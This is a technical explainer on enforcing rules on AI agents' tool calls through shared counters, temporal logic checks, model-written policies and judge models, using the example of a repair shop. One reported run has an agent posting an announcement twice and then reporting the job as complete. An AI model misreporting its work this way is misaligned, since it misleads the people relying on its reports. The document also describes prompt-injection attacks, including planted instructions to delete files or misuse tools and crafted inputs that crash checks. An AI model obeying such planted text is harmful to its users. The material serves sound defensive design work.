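Nylas's sample code has this gap. It checks the count, sends the email and only then adds it to its list. The list is also kept in one program's memory, so a restart empties it, and two programs with separate lists could together send twice the limit. antirez likewise says that web servers must share one counter for a limit to apply to all of them together.

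Even with a shared counter, the harness has to reserve a slot before it sends a text, because a second worker could read the counter before the first has written to it. The database counts the texts and, if there are fewer than 20, adds a reservation, all in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the first worker takes the last slot, the second finds 20 and gets a refusal.

LeanGuard, the checking system that Sankar and colleagues built, records a reservation before the tool runs and afterwards records success, failure or an unknown outcome. For example, if a texting service doesn't reply in time, the text may or may not have been sent. In such cases, LeanGuard keeps the reservation, including any quota it used, and doesn't automatically repeat the action. For simulated business applications, Sankar and colleagues added a rule that refuses a new call while an earlier one is unresolved.

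If the text was never sent, keeping the reservation means the shop's 24-hour rule will hold back news of a finished bike for a day. A person, or a later check of the service's delivery records, should establish whether the text was sent before the reservation is released. Releasing it without checking would risk sending the customer the same text twice.

### Duplicates and idempotency keys

Looking for the first message before sending a second doesn't always prevent a duplicate. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes runs in which the researchers made requests fail on purpose. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its request timed out. The agent listed the account's latest posts and then published again. The first post couldn't be in that list because the original request was still in progress. That request went through 90 seconds into the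 test, so the announcement appeared twice. The agent reported the job as complete.

An *idempotency key* is a label the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving service can catch duplicates. The service carries out only one request with each key. In another run, the same model posted to Mastodon with a key made from the product's name, its version and the site. When that request timed out, the agent could repeat it without checking whether the first attempt had worked, and the post appeared only once. These are individual runs, so they don't show how often agents get this right.

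Code can make the key, so the harness needn't rely on the model for it. Nylas derives the key from the incoming email's ID and the action, here "reply". If the notice of an incoming email arrives twice, or a program crashes and restarts, the key is the same and Nylas returns the original result without sending another reply. A model may word its reply differently the second time, in which case the key is still the same but the content differs, and the request fails with an error. If the key were made from the wording, it would change and Nylas would send both replies.

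The repair shop could build its key from the job number and the kind of message, but this only works if the texting service supports such keys. Reservations work with any service and, unlike keys, also protect the hourly limit.

### Rules about what happened earlier

Some rules depend on which actions came before and in what order. The shop might allow a text about a job only after the agent has read that job's record, or allow only one "ready" text per job. Sankar and colleagues write such rules with *past-time operators*, which test the log up to the present:

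- PREVIOUS p is true if p held at the event just before.
- ONCE p is true if p held at some earlier event.
- q SINCE p is true if p held at some earlier event and q has held at every event after it.

In a simplified notation, the shop's rules would be:

```
text about a job:  ONCE (agent read this job's record)
"ready" text:      not ONCE ("ready" text dispatched for this job)
any text:          (no opt-out) SINCE (customer agreed to texts)
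```

The last rule needs SINCE because customers change their minds. A simpler rule, "the customer has never opted out", would go on blocking texts after she had agreed to them again:

| Date | Event | "Never opted out" | "No opt-out since she agreed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She agrees to texts | Allow | Allow |
| 2 April | She opts out | Refuse | Refuse |
| 9 April | She agrees again | Refuse | Allow |

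Each operator can have a *scope*, such as "this job", and a time window. Without the scope, reading any job's record would allow texts about every job. Without the window, a record the agent read on Monday would still satisfy the rule on Friday, even if a mechanic had changed it in between. In the simulated business applications, LeanGuard accepted a user's confirmation of a sensitive action only once, and only within ten minutes.

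The "ready" rule counts dispatched texts rather than delivered ones, so the text becomes unavailable as soon as the harness makes the reservation. A slow reply from the texting service can't lead to a second text.

In the customer-service tests, 411 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped were out of order, mostly because the agent had tried to act before identifying the customer or reading the record. But 164 of the 411 broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, so under that policy they were false blocks. Most of these broke a rule that allowed only one change per retail order, and "at most once" is evidently an easy rule to write too strictly. Sankar and colleagues also replayed 1,390 episodes that had run without LeanGuard. They found 17 out-of-order calls that had gone through and changed records, so these mistakes did damage much less often than one would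 expect from the number of stopped calls.

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system built around rules of order. In its language, the shop's rule about reading the record would be:

```
Before(send_text(job = j1), True, read_job(job = j2), j1 == j2)
```

The agent must call read_job for job j1 before it sends any text about that job. "True" means that the rule covers every such text, and replacing it with a condition would narrow the rule. A rule can also test what the earlier call returned. In the researchers' retail example, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the user, the lookup succeeded and the order belongs to that user.

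When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of earlier calls and translates the list and the rules into logic. A solver then determines whether any future course of events could still satisfy the rules. If τ is the list with the new call added and Ψ the rules, the call may run only if

τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable.

This test can also handle rules about later actions. For example, opening a file doesn't break a rule that the agent must close every file it opens, since the agent may still close it. Agent-C checks such rules again at the end of the session and ends in an error state if a required action hasn't happened.

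When a model writes a forbidden call, Agent-C normally makes it try again without returning a refusal. If Agent-C can control how the model generates text, it discards the call and has the model write a different one from that point. Commercial models don't allow such control, so Agent-C resubmits the whole prompt. The model gets an error message only after a set number of failures. With one small model on retail tasks, the agent completed 42 per cent of tasks when Agent-C replaced only the call and 37 per cent when it resubmitted the prompt.

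Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. All the figures are percentages of tasks:

| Model and tasks | Policy followed, no guard | Policy followed, Agent-C | Completed within policy, no guard | Completed within policy, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
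| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user wanted something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in five of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

The scores of 100 per cent follow from the design, since Agent-C lets through no call that breaks its rules. The completion figures are more informative, but they favour Agent-C somewhat because a task counts only if the agent also followed the policy. An unguarded agent that did the job but broke a rule gets no credit. The gains for the two commercial models are small. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

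Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the records while it runs, and the shop's two workers would break that assumption. A customer could opt out through one worker just after the other had checked her record. Both workers could also send her a "ready" text if each checked only its own list of earlier calls. Rules about the order of actions therefore need the same shared log and reservations as the hourly limit.

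### AgentLTL and rules about the future

Past-time rules suit a check because the log always settles them at the moment of the call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use operators that refer to the future. One of their examples is

G (search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "at some later point", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Code can't enforce this rule before a call runs, because the citation could still come later. A check can enforce only rules with a *bad prefix*, a sequence of calls that breaks the rule whatever happens next. For the rule "Never text about a job before reading its record", any log in which the text comes first is a bad prefix. AgentLTL enforces such rules during the run and scores the others afterwards.

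The researchers gave seven models tasks that required up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools in a set order. Without enforcement, every model did worst at getting the whole sequence right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer 94 per cent of the time but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the full sequence. An owner who checked only the final answers would miss nearly all of those errors. They may be harmless in arithmetic, but an agent that texts a price before looking it up can send the right price only by luck.

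Elkoussy and Perez then tried two kinds of enforcement. "Block-and-warn" stops a call and tells the model about the violation. It raised the average compliance score, a weighted share of the rules that the agent followed, for five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and Gemma-4-31B from 0.79 to 0.96, while two models that had scored well without enforcement dropped slightly. The stricter "soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. In the results table, three models had their lowest scores under soft-block, although the paper's text gives the number as four.

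Block-and-warn is unsuitable for outgoing actions as it stands, because AgentLTL runs a blocked call if the model immediately repeats it exactly, treating the repeat as a deliberate override. AgentLTL reports that models rarely did this, but a hard limit on texts can't depend on that. The constraints it implements also don't include timing rules, so the shop would need separate code for its sending hours.

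They also warn that stopping an agent midway can itself cause harm. Suppose the shop's agent moves a customer's appointment at 19:58 and is ready to text her about it at 20:01. The sending-hours rule blocks the text, so she turns up at the old time. The owner could prevent this with a rule on the calendar tool that allows a change only if the customer could get a text about it before the earlier of the old and new times.

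## Who writes the rules, and how often they are wrong

The repair shop's owner can write five rules by hand because the agent has one job. Developers of a general-purpose assistant can't foresee every task it will be given, so some have a language model write new rules for each request. Both people and models make mistakes when writing rules, which limits how reliable a check can be. Researchers have begun to count these mistakes.

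### The guarantee and its premises

A check supports a guarantee that rests on three premises:

- Every outgoing action goes through the check and runs only if the check allows it.
- The records that the check reads are accurate when the action runs.
- The rules never allow an action that the policy forbids.

If all three hold, no forbidden action runs. Write a for an action, r for the records, w for the true facts and g for the check:

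```
a runs           ⇒  g(a, r) = allow
r = w
g(a, w) = allow  ⇒  the policy permits a
----------------------------------------
a runs           ⇒  the policy permits a
```

The third line requires the policy to permit everything the rules allow, but not the reverse. A check that refused every text would therefore satisfy it. False blocks never break the guarantee, so an owner has to count them separately.

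The guarantee doesn't cover finishing the job either. A refused text breaks no rule, but it tells the customer nothing.

Google is rebuilding access to its office software on the premise that policy checks "have to live in the request path", as two of its executives wrote, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). On 1 February 2027, Google plans to start requiring agents to reach Gmail, Calendar and its other office services through its own MCP servers or command-line tool, which check each request against the organisation's permissions. Conventional applications can keep using the older interfaces, so the checks cover all agents only if Google can tell agents and applications apart. Google therefore requires outside agents to connect under their own client IDs, because an agent using an ordinary application's credentials could avoid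 the new checks.

A configuration error can also leave a gap. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* is the setup guide for a service in which a model judges proposed tool calls. The gateway selects the traffic to judge by its web path, which differs between model providers. If the filter omits the path that an agent's provider uses, the agent's calls get no verdict, and somebody has to notice that the verdicts are missing. The shop could look for such gaps by comparing the messaging company's list of sent texts with the check's own log, since any text without a matching verdict bypassed the check.

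The premise about records does not hold when there are typing errors or late opt-outs. It also does not hold when a check takes its facts from the conversation, because anyone who can write to the agent can then supply those facts.

An owner can't verify the rules by reading the log of allowed and refused calls, because a wrong rule produces as tidy a log as a correct one.

### Four rules for an airline agent

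Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of hand-written rules using the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. One model acts as the airline's agent, another plays the customer, and the benchmark scores the final state of the booking database. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, 78 per cent of the failures were silent, meaning that no tool returned an error.

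The researchers turned parts of the airline's policy into four rules:

- The agent may cancel a booking only if the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments make it eligible.
- A baggage change must charge correctly for free bags and may not remove bags.
- The number of passengers on a booking can't change.
- The agent must read a record before changing it.

| Agent model and runs | Success without rules | Success with four rules | Gain in points (95% interval) |
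|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The 15 new runs used different random seeds and produced almost exactly the same gain, so luck in the original runs doesn't explain it. But they used the same 50 tasks, so they can't show that the rules would help on new ones.

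The rules also made the small model more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from 8 per cent to 26 per cent. Consistency matters in practice because a customer gets only one run.

If the rules caused the gain, it should appear mainly in tasks where a rule refused something. Reddy and colleagues split the overall gain accordingly:

overall gain ≈ share of tasks with a refusal × gain on those tasks

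Rules refused at least one call in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, a gain of 19.2 points before rounding. Because those tasks were 52 per cent of the total, they account for about 10 points of the 12.4-point overall gain. The other 2.4 points come from tasks in which no rule refused a call, and could be due to chance.

In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The rule checks the booking record instead of the customer's claims. With the rules on, agents built on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 passed this task 16 times out of 16, and without them at most once in 16. Blocking the cancellation is enough to pass, because the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. Other tasks require the agent to find a permitted alternative after a refusal. In one of these, the small model kept getting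 the same refusal and failed all five runs. The success figures combine both kinds of task, so they don't measure how often an agent recovers after a refusal.

The evidence from GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, is weaker because nobody has repeated the run and the interval almost reaches zero. On the 18 tasks in which a rule refused a call, the success rate doubled from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent, while on the rest it fell from 76.9 to 74.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that the stronger model still attempts forbidden changes. That is probably true, but a refusal proves an attempted violation only if the rule is correct. On three of the 18 tasks, GPT-5.2 did worse with the rules than without them.

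### Auditing the rules one by one

Reddy and colleagues then compared each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted the refusal as a false block if that solution makes the same call. They included a fifth rule, about basic economy fares, which they had left out of the main test. The last column gives the change in success when they removed one rule from the set of five.

| Rule | False blocks among its refusals | Share correct | Effect of removing it |
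|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 0 of 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Passenger count | 0 of 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy | 3 of 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Read before writing | 20 of 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 40 of 42 | 5% | +3 |

Across all five rules, 63 of 320 refusals (about one in five) were false blocks, and the baggage rule produced 40 of them. The people who wrote that rule had the policy in front of them and still got it wrong. The rule is as deterministic as the cancellation rule, so it makes the same mistake every time.

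The audit can miss false blocks. A policy often permits several ways of doing a job, and if the agent proposed one that the reference solution doesn't use, the audit would count the refusal as correct. The audit also covers only refused calls, so it can't show how many forbidden calls the rules let through.

A few correct refusals are weak evidence that a rule is accurate. If all nine of a rule's refusals have been correct, its long-run rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If all 161 have been correct, the limit is about 2 per cent. Both limits assume that the refusals are independent, but repeated proposals break that assumption, because an agent that proposes the same bad cancellation five times adds five correct refusals to the count.

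Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation rule with nearly all of the twelve-point gain in success. It is the only rule whose removal lowered success, but the drop was just two points, which seems too small to support that claim. The passenger rule was never wrong, yet success rose by four points without it. The paper gives no error range for these effects, and they may be mostly noise. The safer conclusion is that accurate refusals don't guarantee completed tasks, so an owner has to measure both.

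Adding rules did not improve success in two control tests, which help to show where rules are useful. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden calls. With rules added, successful runs on eight of these tasks fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64, a drop that chance could explain. The researchers trace most of the drop to a bug in a rule, which kept refusing calls after the agent had corrected them. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, a rule that checked whether the requested item existed never refused anything in 200 exercises. Success was 52.5 per cent without the rule and 51.0 per cent with it.

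The measured benefit of rules also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks chosen for their many silent violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks that tempt the agent to break policy but found none, so their positive result comes from one simulated airline.

They name other gaps too. They wrote the rules from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, with none held back. They didn't try stating the four rules forcefully in the prompt, which might have achieved some of the gain without coded checks. That probably wouldn't have worked in the task where the customer lies about the facts. Each refusal also included a reason, so part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than from blocking the action.

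### When the check itself breaks

Reddy and colleagues made their check fail-open, meaning that a call runs if a rule's code crashes, to avoid blocking calls for reasons unrelated to the policy. That is reasonable in an experiment on the effect of rules, but in a working system it means the check guarantees only that no forbidden action runs while the check is working.

A fail-closed check refuses the call instead, so the guarantee survives a crash but permitted work stops. The cheaper choice depends on what happens during a failure. Let q be the share of calls arriving then that the policy forbids, H the harm when one of these runs, and D the cost of needlessly refusing a permitted call. Failing closed is better when

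q × H > (1 − q) × D

Suppose that one in a hundred of the shop's proposed texts breaks a rule, that sending one costs the shop £50 in goodwill, and that a needless delay costs £1. Failing open then costs an average of 50p per text and failing closed costs 99p, so failing open is cheaper. If sending a forbidden text cost £500 instead, the average cost of failing open would rise to £5, and failing closed would be much cheaper.

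This calculation holds only if crashes are unrelated to what the agent is trying to do, and an attacker can make them related. If an oddly formatted phone number crashes the check, an attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to write every number in that format. Nearly all the calls made during a failure will then be forbidden ones. The check should therefore fail closed for any outgoing action that an outsider might influence, but it can often safely fail open for a lookup that changes nothing.

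Google's *Driving Developer Excellence* describes changes to the sample code for Model Armor, a service that screens text for prompt injection. The samples now fail closed, which Google calls "secure-by-default", and the documentation discusses the delay this adds. The sample settings for Google's semantic governance service also disable failing open.

Refusing by default also causes false blocks. Google had to rewrite the setup steps for its agent gateway because the gateway's default would have blocked calls that an agent needs to make to Google's platform. The new steps allow those calls automatically.

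### Rules that a model writes for one task

A fixed rule can't suit an assistant that takes any request, because it must allow or forbid a tool regardless of what the user asked for. An agent asked to "refund the person who sent me money last week" needs the tool for sending money, but if the user only asked for a summary of an inbox, any use of that tool would be unauthorized.

In Sapien, the rule engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts work. It drafts the policy with an explanation, then goes through the draft against a checklist, for instance whether the policy allows the read-only tools that the job needs. The policy describes which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. Suppose someone asks an assistant at the repair shop to text the owner of job 112 that her bike is ready and what she owes.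 In Sapien's notation, the policy might be:

```
read_job(id=112)@job .
send_text(to=PREDICATE(is_owner), body=PREDICATE(right_price))

def is_owner(number):
    return number == job.result.phone
```

The dot means "then", and @job saves what the first call returned. The functions is_owner and right_price (whose code would be similar) compare the proposed text with that saved record. This policy stops the agent from texting before it has read the job, texting anyone but the owner, or giving a different price. It also stops a second text, because the permitted sequence ends after the first. Other symbols stand for a choice between calls, repetition, and two subtasks whose steps may mix in any order.

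When an agent mixes subtasks, the engine may be unable to determine which one a call belongs to. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks start with an email search, and the policy doesn't specify the search terms, so after two searches the engine keeps both possible pairings of search and subtask. When the agent tries to forward message 9, the engine keeps only the pairing in which that message is an Acme invoice found by the search for the invoice subtask. If neither pairing fits, it refuses the call.

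Tiffany and colleagues use one model to write rules for another, and avoid circularity by restricting what the rule writer receives. Its input is only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an instruction planted in an email or web page can't reach it. They assume that the rule writer writes faithful rules when its input is clean, but not that it could resist a planted instruction.

The engine later uses data from emails and web pages when it tests a call against a saved record. An attacker who controls that data can influence whether a call passes the test but can't change the test itself. In Progent, a model may revise the rules after reading a tool's output, so text planted in that output could influence the rules.

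Sapien makes one exception, for requests that refer to instructions on a web page. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, the rule writer can't write the full policy before reading the page. The first policy therefore allows the agent only to fetch that page. The rule writer then reads it and adds a policy for the listed tasks. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated to the page, and that an attacker who can edit a person's list doesn't need prompt injection, since adding a task is enough. The argument is convincing for a private list, but much less so for "follow the instructions in this notice" when a stranger wrote the notice. The researchers count such cases as successful attacks in their own results.

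### What Sapien blocks by mistake, and what it lets through

Tiffany and colleagues ran Sapien with four recent models on two benchmarks and found that, with no attacker present, it completed only slightly fewer tasks than an agent without a policy. On AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, the difference was between one and five tasks, depending on the model. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks spread over more than 600 tools. On the full set, run with one model, Sapien's success rate was within 4 per cent of the unrestricted agent's. On a sample of 20 tasks run with all four models, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, against 45 without a policy.

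Most of its false blocks have the same origin. The rule writer has never seen the data that the agent will meet, so it guesses:

- It required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, when the database had "London Luxury".
- A judge model refused a change to the user's rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a single payment.
- Some policies left out a read-only tool that the job turned out to need.

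The hotel error is the same as comparing two spellings of a phone number. A person writing rules for one shop can look at the shop's customer file and correct for this once, but Sapien's rule writer has to guess again with every request. Keeping the rule writer away from untrusted data protects it but also makes these mistakes more likely.

A cruder policy can also block actions that a task needs. For comparison, Tiffany and colleagues had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task. When the task was to carry out a set of jobs sent by email, the model left out the email tool because data might leak, and the task failed because one job required a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the emailed jobs, then allowed email only to the person who had sent them. On Toolathlon, the agent completed more tasks with Sapien than with the plain lists.

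To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely and that every judge model gives the attacker's preferred answer. They then asked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The figures show the share of attacks that the policy rules out:

| Benchmark | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
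| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 1.0 per cent attack rate for Progent on AgentDojo. That test planted instructions in live runs, where the model often ignores them, while these figures assume the attacker never has to persuade the agent. This harsh assumption makes the results more useful as a lower bound, though in some cases the verdict of "blocked" depends on another model's search and then a person's judgement, neither of which is a proof.

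The Toolathlon attacks are harder because the researchers designed them to misuse tools that the task requires. One has the agent write a walking route through dangerous construction zones into the file the user asked for. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien did so because code couldn't judge meaning, usually that of the content of a file or message. The rest on Toolathlon got through because the rules were too loose, often specifying a folder but not the file in it. On AgentDojo, over a third of the successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent say a certain sentence to its user without calling any tool.

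An ambiguous request can also make the policy too permissive. If the inbox holds messages from two people called Bob and the user writes "reply to Bob", the policy permits a reply to either, and one may be an attacker.

The main drawback is the added time. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, while an unrestricted agent finished the whole task in 12 to 62 seconds on average. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. The agent can read the policy there, and it needed about a fifth fewer turns on tasks that both versions completed, which made up some of the delay. A two-minute wait is tolerable for a report that someone will read tomorrow, but the shop is better off using its five fixed rules when it texts a customer who is standing at the counter.

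### Rules that only a model can judge

Code can't decide some conditions from the state alone, however carefully they are written. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a file, code can require that the agent reads the file first and writes only to Alice, but it can't check whether the summary is faithful. Sapien leaves that question to a judge model, which receives only the file and the proposed email. Planted text therefore has fewer ways to reach the judge, although the file may contain some.

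Google offers companies a much broader judge. Its *semantic governance policies*, which were in preview in November 2026, have a language model examine every tool call that an agent's model proposes. Google Cloud describes how it works:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and a gateway intercepts the response before the agent receives it.
2. The gateway sends the call to the judge along with the company's rules, which administrators write in plain English, and the conversation so far.
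3. The judge decides whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If the call passes both tests, the response goes on to the agent. If not, a denial message takes its place and the tool never runs.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* gives Google's example of an agent for a finance team. Its one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to the company's own addresses before the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the financial controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete a folder of drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

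Code could check the addresses in this example, but it would struggle to tell whether an email discusses unreleased results, and even more to tell what the user wanted. A judge is well suited to those two questions, but not to many of Google's other examples. One rule accepts refunds only up to $80, which code can check with a single comparison that gives the same result every time. In the setup guide's sample log, the judge used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund.

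Google acknowledges several limits. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. The service doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them, so calls made with streaming on get no valid verdict. The judge works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so if a rule depends on the date of the earnings announcement, somebody has to put that date into the agent's instructions and keep it current.

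Relying on the conversation is a serious weakness when the user has a reason to lie. Google Cloud's example of good practice is a rule that forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. In the example, the user tells the agent that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the call because the conversation now documents an approval, even though nobody has asked the vice-president. The airline rule in Reddy and colleagues' test stopped this kind of false claim by reading the database. The company should store approvals as records that the agent can't edit and have code check for one.

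The same guidance recommends exact limits and the names of a tool's own parameters. It warns against vague terms such as "reasonable" and "too expensive", and against a rule about "angry shoppers" outside "regular business hours" that names no time zone. The advice is sound, but code could usually enforce a rule that follows it closely.

Google's consumer assistant checks commands and scripts with both fixed rules and a model, according to *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. The rules provide a fast first check. Separate coded rules limit which web addresses the assistant may open or send data to because, Google writes, "no detector catches every injection attempt".

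Google's documentation for semantic governance gives no error rate, so a company has to measure it. The service has a dry-run mode that records each verdict and its reasoning without blocking anything. Someone who knows the policy can count the false blocks among the recorded denials, as Reddy and colleagues did for their coded rules. The reviewer should also sample the allowed calls to find forbidden ones that got through, and submit some calls several times because a judge's verdicts on the same call can vary.

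## What a check can answer, and what a refusal should say

A check that can only allow or refuse is enough to enforce all five of the repair shop's rules, but it may not be enough to get a customer her message. When the model proposes the 20:40 text about the finished bike, the harness could give any of five answers:

| Answer | What the harness does | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Sends the text | The texting service's confirmation |
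| Refuse | Sends nothing | A refusal, with or without a reason |
| Hold | Stores the text and sends it at 08:00 | A note that the text is in a queue |
| Change the call | Sends the same words by email, say | A note of what it sent instead |
| Ask a person | Shows the text to the owner | The result of the owner's decision |

Existing products offer different answers from this list. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its coding agent, attach *hooks*, which are scripts that run at set points, such as just before a tool call. A hook can allow the call, deny it, rewrite its arguments, ask the user, or "defer" it, which pauses the run while another program collects an answer. If hooks disagree, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, allow. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification also lets a check redact part of the content it is judging. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a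 harness with only three answers: allow, deny, or ask for confirmation. None of these systems has an answer that means "hold this until 08:00", so the shop would have to build a queue into its texting tool.

### What a monitor gains by editing

Security researchers studied the value of these extra answers long before AI agents existed. In an early theory, a monitor watched a program's actions and halted the program just before a forbidden one. In the shop, that would end the agent's run at 20:40, along with its unfinished work for other customers. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the monitor as an editor instead. It reads the sequence of actions that the program proposes and produces the sequence that reaches the outside world. They define four kinds:

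- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions while the program carries on.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

A good monitor has to meet two requirements. Write σ for the proposed sequence and σ′ for the sequence that the monitor lets out:

```
Soundness:     σ′ obeys the policy
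Transparency:  if σ obeys the policy, then σ′ ≅ σ
```

The sign ≅ means "has the same effect as". A monitor that lets nothing out is sound but not transparent.

Suppose the shop's owner requires every appointment change to be followed by a text telling the customer. A change breaks this rule until the text is sent. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good response when the model proposes a change. If it allows the change, the text may never follow, and if it halts the run, it may stop an agent that was about to send the text. An edit automaton can store the change and insert it just before the text once the model proposes one. If the model never does, the appointment stays where it was.

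This works only if the program continues without waiting for a result. Ligatti and colleagues prove that the extra powers add nothing if the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before examining the next. Every kind of monitor can then enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation no later action can undo. The proof assumes that the program may propose any sequence of actions, as an agent can. Ligatti and colleagues recommend this strict requirement where a delay would change what the program does, as it usually would if the program needs a returned value to continue. An agent is such a program, because the model reads the calendar's reply before it writes the text.

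The shop's five rules are all safety properties because no later action can unsend a text, so plain refusals are enough to enforce them completely. Holding, changing and asking are worth adding only because they help the agent finish its work.

Ligatti and Reddy later modelled programs that wait for a response, in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (2010). Their monitor must respond to everything it receives, either by passing an action to the system or by returning a result to the program. In one example, a program asks to shut the computer down. The monitor shows the user a confirmation box, shuts down if the user clicks OK, and returns an empty result if the user cancels. The box is the "ask a person" answer, and the empty result is close to a bare refusal.

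The model suits tool calls well. When a check refuses a call, it returns its own result, so the check's author has to make that result true. If the harness drops the 20:40 text and returns the usual confirmation, the agent will tell the mechanic that the customer knows her bike is ready. The appointment rule can work with a truthful result, such as "The change will take effect when you text the customer", because the agent can then write the text.

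A monitor that inserts missing actions can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. One of Ligatti and colleagues' examples is a San Francisco cable car where every passenger must show a ticket. If someone boards without showing one, the monitor inserts that action. A harness could similarly insert a read_job call before any text about a job that the agent hasn't looked up. The log would then show the lookup before the text, but the model would have written the text without seeing the record, which the owner made the rule to prevent.

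### A queue or a refusal

Under the theory, discarding the 20:40 text is as sound as sending it at 08:00. A queue suits this text because "Your bike is ready" is just as useful in the morning, and the harness can send it without calling the model again, even if the agent's run has ended. The agent couldn't send it in the morning unless the harness started it again, because a model has no timer and does nothing between turns.

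The queue fails when the message has a deadline. Suppose the shop runs a repair class at 19:30, and at 19:00 the model proposes the text "Reminder: your class starts at 19:30." The customer got a text about a spare part at 08:00 that morning, so the one-text-a-day rule blocks another until 08:00 the next day. A queue would send the reminder then, after the class has ended, and she may think the class is that evening. No rule would have been broken, and nobody would have known at 19:00 that the reminder would be late.

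A refusal at 19:00 leaves half an hour for someone to phone her. The harness can tell the two cases apart if each text has a deadline d, after which it is no longer worth sending. With t* as the earliest permitted time:

```
t* ≤ d   →  hold the text and send it at t*
t* > d   →  refuse now, and give the reason
no d     →  refuse now, and let the model decide
```

For the reminder, the harness can take the deadline d from the class's start time in the booking system. For other texts, the model could supply it as an argument. A wrong deadline does fairly little harm. It can delay or lose a message, but it can't get a forbidden one sent, because the harness still tests every rule before sending. The owner can mark standard messages such as "ready for collection" as valid for two days, which would let the queue handle most of the shop's evening texts.

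The harness still has to tell the model that the text was queued. Otherwise, the model may propose another text or promise the customer something different in the meantime. If the queued text fails a rule in the morning, the agent may no longer be running, so the harness should report the failure to a person.

Changing a call is riskier than holding it, because the harness then sends something the model didn't propose. It is reasonable when the change keeps the meaning, such as putting a phone number into standard form, or when the model has asked for it, such as filling in a price placeholder. Changes also complicate review. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a server reviews the model's calls. If a hook rewrites a call after the review, Claude Code can deny it, because the server reviewed the original version. The model may then propose the rewritten call itself. If the two match exactly, Claude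 Code discards any further rewriting, so that the version that runs is the one the server reviewed. The shop's harness should likewise make its changes first and test the rules on the final text.

### What would cure the refusal

If the harness does refuse, the model's best response depends on what would make the action permissible:

| What would cure it | Example from the shop | Proper response |
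|---|---|---|
| Time | It is 20:40 | Reschedule |
| Different content | The text gives the wrong price | Rephrase |
| An earlier step | The agent hasn't read the job record | Do the step, then propose the text again |
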